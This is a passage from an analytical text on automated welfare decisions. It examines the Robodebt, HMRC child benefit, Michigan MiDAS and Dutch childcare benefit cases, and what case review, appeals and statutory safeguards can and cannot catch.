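Omissions are easiest to overlook in data collected for another purpose, because every figure may be accurate. A tax office that assesses people once a year needs a correct annual total and has little reason to record which fortnight the money came in. A benefits office that uses that total can't recover the dates by checking it more carefully.

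### Why reviewers and confidence scores miss the gap

Suppose the office stops asking claimants what they earned and takes the figure from the tax data instead. Two shop assistants now have identical files, each showing March pay of 1,510 euros. One earned that much, but the other earned 900 and her employer filed twice. Any program that works from the files, including a language model, will give both women the same result, because nothing in the files distinguishes them. So will a caseworker who reads only the files, whether he spends two minutes on each or 45, and an auditor who works from the same files will agree with him.

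This limits how many errors review can catch. If a share *q* of errors can't be detected from the record, reviewers who see only the record can catch at most 1 − *q* of all errors. Suppose 3% of a million decisions are wrong and a third of those errors can't be detected from the record. A flawless audit of the files will then find an error rate of 2% and miss 10,000 wrong decisions.

Escalating cases by confidence has the same weakness, because a confidence score measures how clearly the record supports an outcome. The recorded income is well above the limit of 1,400 euros, so the software would refuse both claims with high confidence. A statistical model trained on cases that were later investigated properly could do slightly better. If one in ten refusals like these had turned out to be wrong, the model might give each a confidence of 90%, but it would give both women the same score. If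 the office escalated everything below 95%, both claims would go to an official, which helps only if the official does more than reread the file.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied annual tax data to a benefit that depended on fortnightly income. The Department of Human Services ran it from July 2015, at first as a pilot, until November 2019. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's annual pay from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

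For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claim benefit in the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings for those fortnights. Spreading the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each. Under a simplified rule, not the Australian one, the benefit might be A$700 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
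|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$300 |
| Resulting "debt" | A$0 | 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 |

She owes nothing, but the program calculates that she has A$13,000 of undeclared income and a debt of A$5,200. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights she works, so the errors cancel out over the year. They don't cancel out in the debt calculation, because she claims only in the fortnights when averaging overstates her income.

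More generally, if a person earns *w* in each of *k* fortnights and claims benefit in the rest, the program invents income of

*wk*(26 − *k*) / 26

This is zero for someone who works all year and highest at *k* = 13, when a person works for exactly half the year. A tester who tried the program on people with steady jobs would therefore have found nothing wrong, but benefit claimants often don't have steady jobs. An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

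In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the new approach wouldn't change how officials assessed income. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's account of this. The package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

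People who appealed began to win. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions, according to Shorten, the responsible minister in a later government, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that in March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, concluded that raising debts by averaging was unlawful. The scheme continued, and the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Australian Government cites about 220,000 income reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under the programmes that followed, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after the tribunal had started to object.

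The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints, also looked into the scheme and found in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The Ombudsman had an incomplete record too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It concluded that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

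In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law, and the government ended the practice two months later. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

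The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government would pay another A$112 million. A second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no right to demand. The settlements alone come to about A$1,500 for each of the 433,000 people, enough to have paid for many phone calls to their employers.

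The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. It made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. It also recommended a system to alert senior officials to significant tribunal rulings.

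Matching tax data with benefit claims had some use. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information people supplied, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). An annual income total that doesn't match the fortnightly reports is a good reason to ask someone about their earnings. Robodebt treated the mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

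### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Between August and October 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for almost 24,000 people whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the United Kingdom. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024–25 it lost an estimated £270 million, or 2% of spending on the benefit, to fraud and error, and unreported moves abroad were one of the main causes.

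The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data couldn't establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

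HMRC first tried this in a 2024 pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before it contacted anyone, experienced staff searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs that claimants still worked in Britain. They removed 527 people from the list. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence.

HMRC dropped the early PAYE check when it expanded the scheme. A minister told Parliament that HMRC did this to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025), but the National Audit Office found that staffing was the main reason. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The travel data also came to cover five years instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only afterwards.

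HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave Parliament's Treasury Committee the latest results in September 2026. Here they are beside those of the pilot:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Claimants found eligible | 1,411 (39%) | about 14,400 (61%) |
| Claimants found ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | about 9,300 (39%) |

About 100 cases from the rollout were still open in July 2026, and earlier counts varied considerably. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported 17,048 resumed payments, but HMRC later found that its early figures had wrongly included cases it never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The share of people found ineligible also depended on when the cases were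 counted, because HMRC took longer to confirm that someone was ineligible. On the corrected figures, that share was 8% of cases closed by December and 41% of those closed by February.

The travel data had several faults. Airlines supply passengers' details before departure, so the data included people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* reports that one family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness, and HMRC wrote to them two years later. The data also lacked return journeys for people who flew out and came home by ferry or train, and for people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove home. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 (90%) eligible.

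Other errors are harder to explain. A man from Staines-upon-Thames flew to Vienna and back through Heathrow with his family, but HMRC had no record of their return (The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*). Some enquiries were about children born after the supposed absence.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it hadn't automated these decisions and that staff had suspended the payments manually. This made little difference to a family that had come home by ferry, because staff had a record of the family's flight out but not of their return.

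The missing PAYE check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC ran a simplified version in October and November, it restored 5,327 payments. Had HMRC run the same check first, it would still have suspended payments to about 9,100 eligible claimants. PAYE doesn't cover self-employed people, for example. The pilot did include the check, and it still suspended payments to almost two eligible claimants for every three ineligible ones. HMRC took the pilot's results as support for immediate suspension because its other child benefit enquiries found only 50% of claimants ineligible.

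### Asking before deciding

Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to reply before it suspends their child benefit. At 2026–27 rates, a month of child benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two, so paying 9,300 ineligible families for an extra month would cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, some of which HMRC could recover. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Asking first would have used up 2% or 3% of those savings and spared thousands of eligible families a sudden loss of income.

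HMRC also restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases HMRC closed under the new process were ineligible. That share may rise if ineligible cases again take longer to close.

How an agency asks for missing information also matters. In the first rollout, people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Someone who had cancelled a holiday needed to answer only whether they had made the trip. It is better to name the gap in the record ("we have no record of your return from Lisbon in October 2023") and explain what would fill it. A language model could draft such questions cheaply.

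An agency also has to decide how to treat people who don't reply. Robodebt asked people before it raised a debt, but it treated a failure to answer as confirmation. HMRC likewise ends payments to people who don't reply, so the 9,300 claimants it found ineligible may include eligible people who moved house, were ill or gave up on the form. That number has already fallen from 9,600 as people asked HMRC to reconsider, but many people who could challenge a decision never do. An agency that gets no reply could phone the person or check another register before it stops a payment. It would be sensible to do this where the person would lose most, since doing it for everyone could cost more than it saves.

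### A duty to find the facts

Some legal systems make the agency responsible for finding facts missing from the record. Section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to investigate the facts on their own initiative, including facts that favour the person concerned. An authority that issues decisions automatically must also consider relevant information from the person that the automatic process wouldn't have found. English courts expect officials to make reasonable enquiries, which lawyers call the Tameside duty.

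Under a rule like the German one, an office that received the shop assistant's letter about her employer's mistake couldn't reply that its system takes earnings only from tax data. The rule does less for people who don't know which figure the office used. The shop assistant has to see the 1,510 before the office refuses her claim, so the rule works best when the agency shows people the facts it intends to rely on.

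Officials' duty to investigate should be limited to what is proportionate. A short phone call can settle a mismatch between a form and the tax data, but finding out how often a friend stays the night might take a home visit, which costs much more and is far more intrusive. HMRC's requests for bank statements and medical records also distressed some claimants.

### Room for doubt in the record

Software can't act on doubt that its database has no way to store. Many databases have a field such as "returned to UK" that accepts only yes or no, so a programmer has to turn "we found no return flight" into "no". The database could instead store a third value, "unknown", along with the source and date of each fact. The program would then apply two rules:

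- Grant or continue the payment if the record confirms every condition.
- Refuse or stop it only if the record confirms that a condition fails.

Everything else goes to a person, who asks a question. A family with an outward flight and no return would be marked "unknown", because the data didn't cover ferries, trains or the Irish border. Marking fortnightly income as unknown would have stopped Robodebt from raising debts by averaging alone, since an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in each fortnight. But if officials mark too much as unknown, the office will again have to examine most cases by hand.

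A free-text box can deal with facts that fit no other field, if somebody reads it. Germany's Fiscal Code requires tax returns that may be assessed fully automatically to include a box where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should consider. An entry there is a reason to take the return out of automatic processing. On the income support form, the shop assistant could write "a friend stays three nights a week, does he count?" and an official would see it.

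Notes about people also need careful upkeep. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency record circumstances that might prevent someone from responding to a compliance check. It also recommended that the agency stop letting markers of vulnerability expire automatically, and contact the person before removing one. When a marker expires, the person appears to be no longer vulnerable only because the agency hasn't asked recently, much as a missing flight was taken to mean emigration.

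### When officials know more than the software

Officials must be allowed to use what they learn by phone. In late 2025 HMRC began allowing claimants to confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. This restored payments faster but made it easier for ineligible people to keep them. The National Audit Office calculates that 54% of the matches investigated in the pilot were found ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout, and HMRC thinks the phone calls explain the difference. If the true share in the rollout was also 54%, about 3,500 ineligible claimants kept their benefit. That is a rough guess, because the rollout covered a longer period of travel and may have picked up more people who had come home.

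Evidence from experiments and court data on how people use extra information is also mixed. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), people estimated house prices with the help of a model. Some could also see a photograph of the house, which the model didn't have. They used it to correct the model's estimates, and together they and the model did better than either did alone.

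In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who predicted product demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes knew something it didn't. The participants tended to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in roughly fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful extra knowledge. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew more than it did and not closely enough when they didn't. If the software put the shop assistant's income at 1,510 euros and her employer said she earned 900, the caseworker should discard the software's figure altogether. A caseworker who always gave that figure 85% of the weight would instead put her income at about 1,419 euros and still refuse her claim.

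*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Every judge had extra information from seeing the defendant in person, but few used it to improve on the algorithm.

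Benefits officials may make better use of what they learn than these judges did, because an employer can confirm a payslip, while a judge's impression of a defendant is hard to verify. The Allegheny County call screeners seem to have made better use of what they learned when they looked up facts that the risk tool had missed. Offices can make this more likely by having officials write down each new fact and its source, so that an auditor can check it and next month's decision will start from a corrected record.

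An agency can also test whether its officials know anything useful that the record lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes pairing cases with nearly identical records, swapping the experts' decisions within pairs at random, and checking whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the experts' decisions show no sign of information beyond the record. The paper found that emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with suspected gastrointestinal bleeding did contain such information, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate overall.

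A benefits office could do this with claims that it later investigates fully. Suppose it finds 100 pairs of claims with matching files. In each pair, officials granted one claim and refused the other, and only one claimant was eligible. Officials with no extra knowledge would pick the right claimant in about 50 pairs. If they were right in 65, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries, they would almost certainly know something that isn't in the file. The office could then ask them what it is and consider adding a field for it.

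## High-stakes and contested decisions: what appeals detect and what they miss

Suppose the office refuses the shop assistant's claim. The letter lists her March income as 1,510 euros, which she knows is wrong, so she appeals and encloses a note from her employer. Her appeal brings the case to review without an auditor having to pick it out of a million, and the note gives the office evidence that no reviewer could have found in her file.

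Appeals are good at finding errors that don't show in the case record. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), hearings often bring out facts the agency never had. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of unemployment cases. A random audit of any tolerable office would find errors far less often. Judges can also reject an agency's reading of the law, as an Australian tribunal did with Robodebt.

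Appeals also cost the agency little, since it defends only disputed decisions, but it learns nothing from the people who don't dispute theirs.

### Michigan's fraud system

In late 2013 Michigan launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system for unemployment insurance. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state report described the system as designed to run without human intervention. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains how MiDAS handled suspected fraud.

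MiDAS looked for conflicts between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If the person didn't reply, the program recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person denied any intent. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

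Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014, after a former employer alleged that she had quit voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the agency issued a new decision in her case in February 2017.

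On paper, the system had several checks. The agency asked people for their side before it decided, but it treated silence as guilt, and its new questionnaire no longer warned people of this. Staff made some of the decisions, but they followed the same "logic trees" as the program. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that an examiner review every decision the system proposed. (It also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and would have required a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the system.)

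People could appeal, but the notices made this hard. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the person had lied. They also didn't mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late, even though many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline.

Some people did appeal, and the judges noticed the problem early. Government Technology reports that by the spring and early summer of 2014, claimants were showing them records that disproved the accusations and that the agency should already have had. In July 2014 one judge wrote that a fraud notice "was issued in error due to the MiDAS system". Her ruling settled only that person's case, and the agency kept making automatic fraud decisions until August 2015.

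### The cases nobody appealed

After settling a federal lawsuit, Michigan reviewed the cases that people hadn't appealed. Such reviews are unusual, and this one offers evidence of what appeals miss.

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | not included |
| Not appealed, decided by the program | 40,195 | 85% |
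| Not appealed, passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Only 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases, about 7.3%, had gone through appeals. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found that 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. If that rate held for all 4,955 cases, appeals would have overturned about 4,600 findings. The review overturned another 43,928, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, so appeals would have accounted for roughly 9% of all reversals.

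Decisions were wrong in 92% of the cases that people appealed and 70% of the cases that they didn't. An appeal was therefore some evidence of an error, but the lack of one was very poor evidence that a decision was correct. A manager who inferred from a 7% appeal rate that 93% of decisions were sound would have been badly wrong.

These figures measure wrong findings of fraud. Most people whose cases were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, so they may still have owed the original sum, but not the penalty. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In a later batch, 72% of the reversals involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged across weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment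 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robodebt involved much the same mistake with annual pay.

Some of the reasons people don't appeal have little to do with whether the decision is right. For example, they may not know what they would be disputing. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli discusses an imaginary restaurant owner, based on a real Dutch case, who applies for pandemic support online. She sees on the screen that she is ineligible, but she gets no reason and can't change anything, so she can't tell whether a typing error caused the refusal. Conticelli thinks a refusal without reasons or a hearing would probably be open to review, but the owner would have to challenge it first.

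British courts have repeatedly criticised benefit letters that omit details such as which earlier decision is changing and from what date, according to CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023). After 13 months, a claimant can seek a revision only on certain grounds. People who are ill, have moved house or can't get advice are especially likely to miss such deadlines. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* points out that telling someone a machine made the decision doesn't help if they lack the support to challenge it.

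Appeals rarely reveal wrongful grants. If the office pays someone who doesn't qualify, that person has no reason to appeal, and usually nobody else knows about the payment. An office that learned only from appeals would keep adjusting its software to pay out more, without finding out how much of the extra money went to people who don't qualify.

### From wrong refusals to a visible pattern

Suppose an office makes 1,000 first refusals a week, and 20 of them are wrong because of a defect. At Michigan's appeal rate of 7.3%, about 1.5 of those 20 people appeal. Suppose also that people take four weeks to appeal, appeals take another 12 weeks to decide, and officials see a pattern once five affected people have won.

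| Stage | Week | People wrongly refused so far |
|---|---|---|
| The office refuses the fifth person who will appeal | 3.4 | 68 |
| The fifth appeal arrives | 7.4 | 148 |
| The fifth appeal succeeds | 19.4 | 388 |

About 28 of the 388 people will have appealed or be about to, and the office has to find the other 360 itself. Most of the delay comes from waiting for decisions, so halving the decision time would bring detection forward by six weeks, while doubling the appeal rate would bring it forward by less than two.

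The result is much worse if the defect affects people who rarely appeal. Suppose it affects people who recently moved, whose letters go to the wrong address, and only 1% of them appeal. Detection then takes 41 weeks, by which time the office has wrongly refused 820 people.

Even the first calculation holds only if somebody connects the five appeals. If other refused claimants appeal at the same rate, the office receives about 72 other appeals a week, so the defect increases the total by only 2%. Different judges will probably hear the five cases, and each will see only a single person with a strange problem. To find the pattern, the office has to record why each appeal succeeded and search those reasons for repeats. When it finds one, it should search its logs for everyone the same fault affected, including those who never complained.

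### What high stakes change

For many decisions, a late correction is good enough. If the shop assistant gets her 400 euros six months late with interest, she may be no worse off. But if she lost her flat while waiting, the payment won't get it back.

A $20 million settlement in Michigan received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic fraud decisions stopped (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people were to share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), or roughly $6,700 each. Some of them had lost wages and tax refunds years earlier.

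One remedy is to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The same agency repeated this mistake during the pandemic, when it ordered people to repay benefits before determining whether their protests or appeals were on time, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). A judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025, LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025) reports. If collection pauses during disputes, some people who owe money will appeal to gain time. A pause also helps only those who appeal, so the agency should check severe decisions before acting on them.

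Software errors also tend to occur in batches. Suppose caseworkers make 100,000 decisions a year and get 1% wrong, independently of each other. The office can expect between about 940 and 1,060 errors nearly every year, and can staff its appeals accordingly. Now suppose software makes no errors in most years but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a defect that affects 10,000 people. The average is still 1,000 errors a year, but in a bad year the office has to deal with 10,000 people harmed in the same way.

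High average accuracy also can't justify a decision to the person it affects. Software that is right 99% of the time may be better than the staff it replaced, which is a good reason to use it. But an honest person accused of fraud is still entitled to a decision based on her own facts, however accurate the office is in other cases. This matters little for routine renewals and a great deal for fraud findings, removals from the country and decisions to take a child into care.

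That duty costs money that the agency could have spent on faster payments for everyone. In Michigan the cost would have been modest. Examining each of the 67,739 fraud findings for 45 minutes would have taken about 51,000 hours, or about 18 officials working over the 23 months. Those officials would also have needed the freedom to depart from the logic trees, since investigators handled a third of the unappealed cases and the review still reversed 44% of their findings.

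### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Michigan most people never appealed. In the Netherlands many parents did, and for years the courts ruled against them.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents who use registered childcare a benefit, often in advance, that covers much of the cost, and parents pay the rest. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received 12,000 euros and paid 300 euros too little could therefore owe 12,000. The authority denied ordinary payment plans to parents it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Tens of thousands of families got into trouble, and some lost their homes.

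From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for the risk that they were wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials got no information about why the model had given a high score. In other cases, the authority suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to its customers as a group, before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong.

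The parents had more safeguards than the people MiDAS accused. An official looked at their files, and they could object to the tax authority and go to court. But the authority was slow to decide objections and gave courts incomplete files. More importantly, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. Until then, an appeal could succeed if the authority had misread a receipt, but not because the debt was grossly disproportionate to the mistake.

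Some people inside and outside the authority saw the problem sooner. In early 2017 one of its legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers didn't act on her memo. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families who had used one childminding agency, and recommended compensation. While the courts were asking whether the treatment followed the rule, the Ombudsman could consider whether it was fair but couldn't order compensation.

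In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The affair shows that an agency can win most of its appeals and still do great harm if the courts share its reading of the law. It isn't simply a failure of automation, because people made the rule and applied it. A fixed-rule program would have calculated the same debts.

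### When the appeal body is full

Appeals also depend on someone having time to hear them. Michigan's appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a chart in the state audit that FOX 17 covered. That is over five times the number of MiDAS-period fraud cases resolved through appeals, so most of the backlog presumably concerned other disputes, which were in the same queue as the fraud cases.

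A queue like this can outlast the defect that caused it. Suppose a tribunal can decide 2,000 appeals a month and usually receives 1,900. A software fault adds 500 a month for a year, so the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 4,800. After the agency fixes the fault, the tribunal can reduce the backlog by only 100 appeals a month, so clearing it takes four years. During that time, new errors take longer to detect because, as in the earlier example, detection depends mainly on how quickly appeals are decided.

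AI may increase the number of appeals. A language model can turn a refusal letter and a few facts into a competent appeal in minutes, which should help people who struggle with official writing. How many benefit appeals are already written this way is unclear, but in this example, an increase of just over 5% would push arrivals above 2,000 a month, and the backlog would then grow indefinitely. The extra work is worthwhile if more wrongly refused people appeal, but if most of the new appeals are hopeless, they will delay the good ones.

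Hiring more judges would help, but it is slow. When many appeals raise the same point, the tribunal can save time by deciding one of them first, and the agency can then apply the result to the rest. The agency can also reopen affected cases itself. Michigan's review overturned more than 43,000 findings without a hearing for each and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. If the agency had started this review in July 2014, when the judge blamed MiDAS in writing, it would have had far fewer cases to reopen.

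### New Zealand's statutory answer

New Zealand has written the right to appeal automated benefit decisions into law. The New Zealand Parliament's *Child Support (Pass On) Acts Amendment Act 2023* (2023) let the Ministry of Social Development automate certain decisions about child support payments, and attached several safeguards:

- A person has the same rights of appeal and review as if an official had made the decision.
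- One or more people must always be available, as an alternative, to make the decision.
- An official may replace the software's decision with another lawful one, but only if it is more favourable to the person affected.

The power to replace a decision is sensible because an official who spots a wrongful refusal can fix it without waiting for an appeal. However, the Act states that officials don't have to use this power. The human alternative is also weaker than it sounds, because it is a condition for approving the software and the section doesn't state that a claimant can insist on a human decision.

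In May 2026 New Zealand's Parliament passed a law under urgency that extended automation to potentially any benefit decision, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry said the changes wouldn't involve generative AI. Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed the old limits on which decisions the software could make and listed topics that the ministry's standard for automated decisions must cover, including human oversight.

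The current standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), requires the ministry to tell each person the outcome, who is accountable for it, and how and by when to challenge it. People must handle the challenge, and they must have the power to correct the decision and to consider information the software did not. That last power would matter a lot to the shop assistant, whose evidence is outside the record. If she were in New Zealand and lost at the first stage, before a Benefit Review Committee, she would have 60 working days to appeal to an independent three-member tribunal, according to Community Law's *Right of appeal to independent Tribunal*.

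These rules would have avoided some of Michigan's failures, especially the confusing notices. But people accused by MiDAS also had a formal right of appeal, and preserving an existing right doesn't help people who never use it. Since July 2026 the ministry has used software to review two benefits for people who care for other people's children. A second *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), also in the New Zealand Gazette, states that the software suspends payments if the carer doesn't respond in time.

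This is much milder than treating silence as fraud. In its disclosure statement on the new law, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development promises at least 20 working days' notice where practicable and says people can reply by phone, post or online. For the medical and school-leaver reviews that the law also covers, most benefits end after eight weeks without a response. The people least able to reply to the ministry may also be least able to appeal.

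The Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about how broad the new power was. CCS Disability Action objects that the Ministry of Social Development can change its standard without going to Parliament. The ministry can do this, but it must first consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, and it can't drop any of the listed topics. The ministry also considered having outsiders review its compliance, but rejected this in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, citing high costs and too few people with the right skills.

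### Should more appeals mean less automation?

An agency could apply Donaldson's idea of matching an agent's freedom to the evidence through a rule that automatically reduces software's freedom when appeals rise. Usefully, the rule would take effect without anyone having to admit a mistake first. Michigan's agency had its judges' rulings for a year before it acted, and Robodebt continued long after tribunals first ruled against it.

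The number of appeals is a poor trigger. It rises when the caseload grows, when a charity opens an advice centre, or when people start using AI to write appeals. It also rises when the agency explains appeal rights more clearly, so an agency that could lose its software if appeals increased would have a reason to keep its letters vague.

The share of appeals that succeed works better. Suppose Michigan had adopted a rule that automatic fraud decisions must stop if at least 20 of any 25 consecutive appeals succeeded. At the ordinary success rate of 41%, a given batch of 25 would trip the rule by chance about once in 12,000 times. At the 92% seen in fraud cases, it would do so about 99% of the time. Had this stopped the decisions in August 2014, and if findings were spread evenly over the period, about 35,000 people's cases would never have arisen. (Strictly, 35,000 findings, since some people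 had more than one.)

The agency would also have to count the appeals it concedes before a hearing. Otherwise it could avoid recorded losses by conceding every appeal that looked likely to succeed.

This rule would have failed in the Netherlands, where the courts upheld the harsh reading and the success rate gave little warning. It would also miss the defect in the worked example, which raises the success rate only from 41% to about 42%. For defects this small, the recorded reasons matter more than any rate.

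An alarm about one kind of refusal shouldn't lead an agency to go back to having officials make every grant. The New Zealand ministry estimates that granting its winter heating payment by hand would take about 600 staff eight weeks. With more than 900,000 recipients, that is roughly 12 minutes per recipient for a payment that software can grant from a list.

When monitoring finds a problem, New Zealand's standard requires the ministry either to correct it as soon as practicable, with a named manager accepting the risk in the meantime, or to involve people substantially in the decision. No numerical threshold determines which option the ministry must take, and claimants bear the consequences of the risk the manager accepts. A better rule would immediately pause new penalties, suspensions and debt collection in the affected class of decisions, let grants continue, and give the agency a month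 to find the cause. If the agency couldn't find it, officials would take over those decisions, working from the law and the claimant's evidence instead of the program's rules.

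## When AI prepares the case and an official decides

When officials take over decisions from software, an AI agent can still prepare the case while an official chooses the outcome, an arrangement called the prepare-and-decide split. Donaldson recommends it for first refusals, new debts and any other decision that cuts off someone's money. It is also recommended there for cases where the rules are hard to encode or the record can't capture what mattered.

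Having AI prepare the case and an official decide it can save time, because caseworkers spend much of their day reading and typing, which AI does quickly. But quick sign-off on automated decisions also leaves the final decision to a person, and it misses most errors. Having AI prepare the case is better than quick sign-off only if the outcome is still open when the official starts work.

### What the agent may read, draft and send

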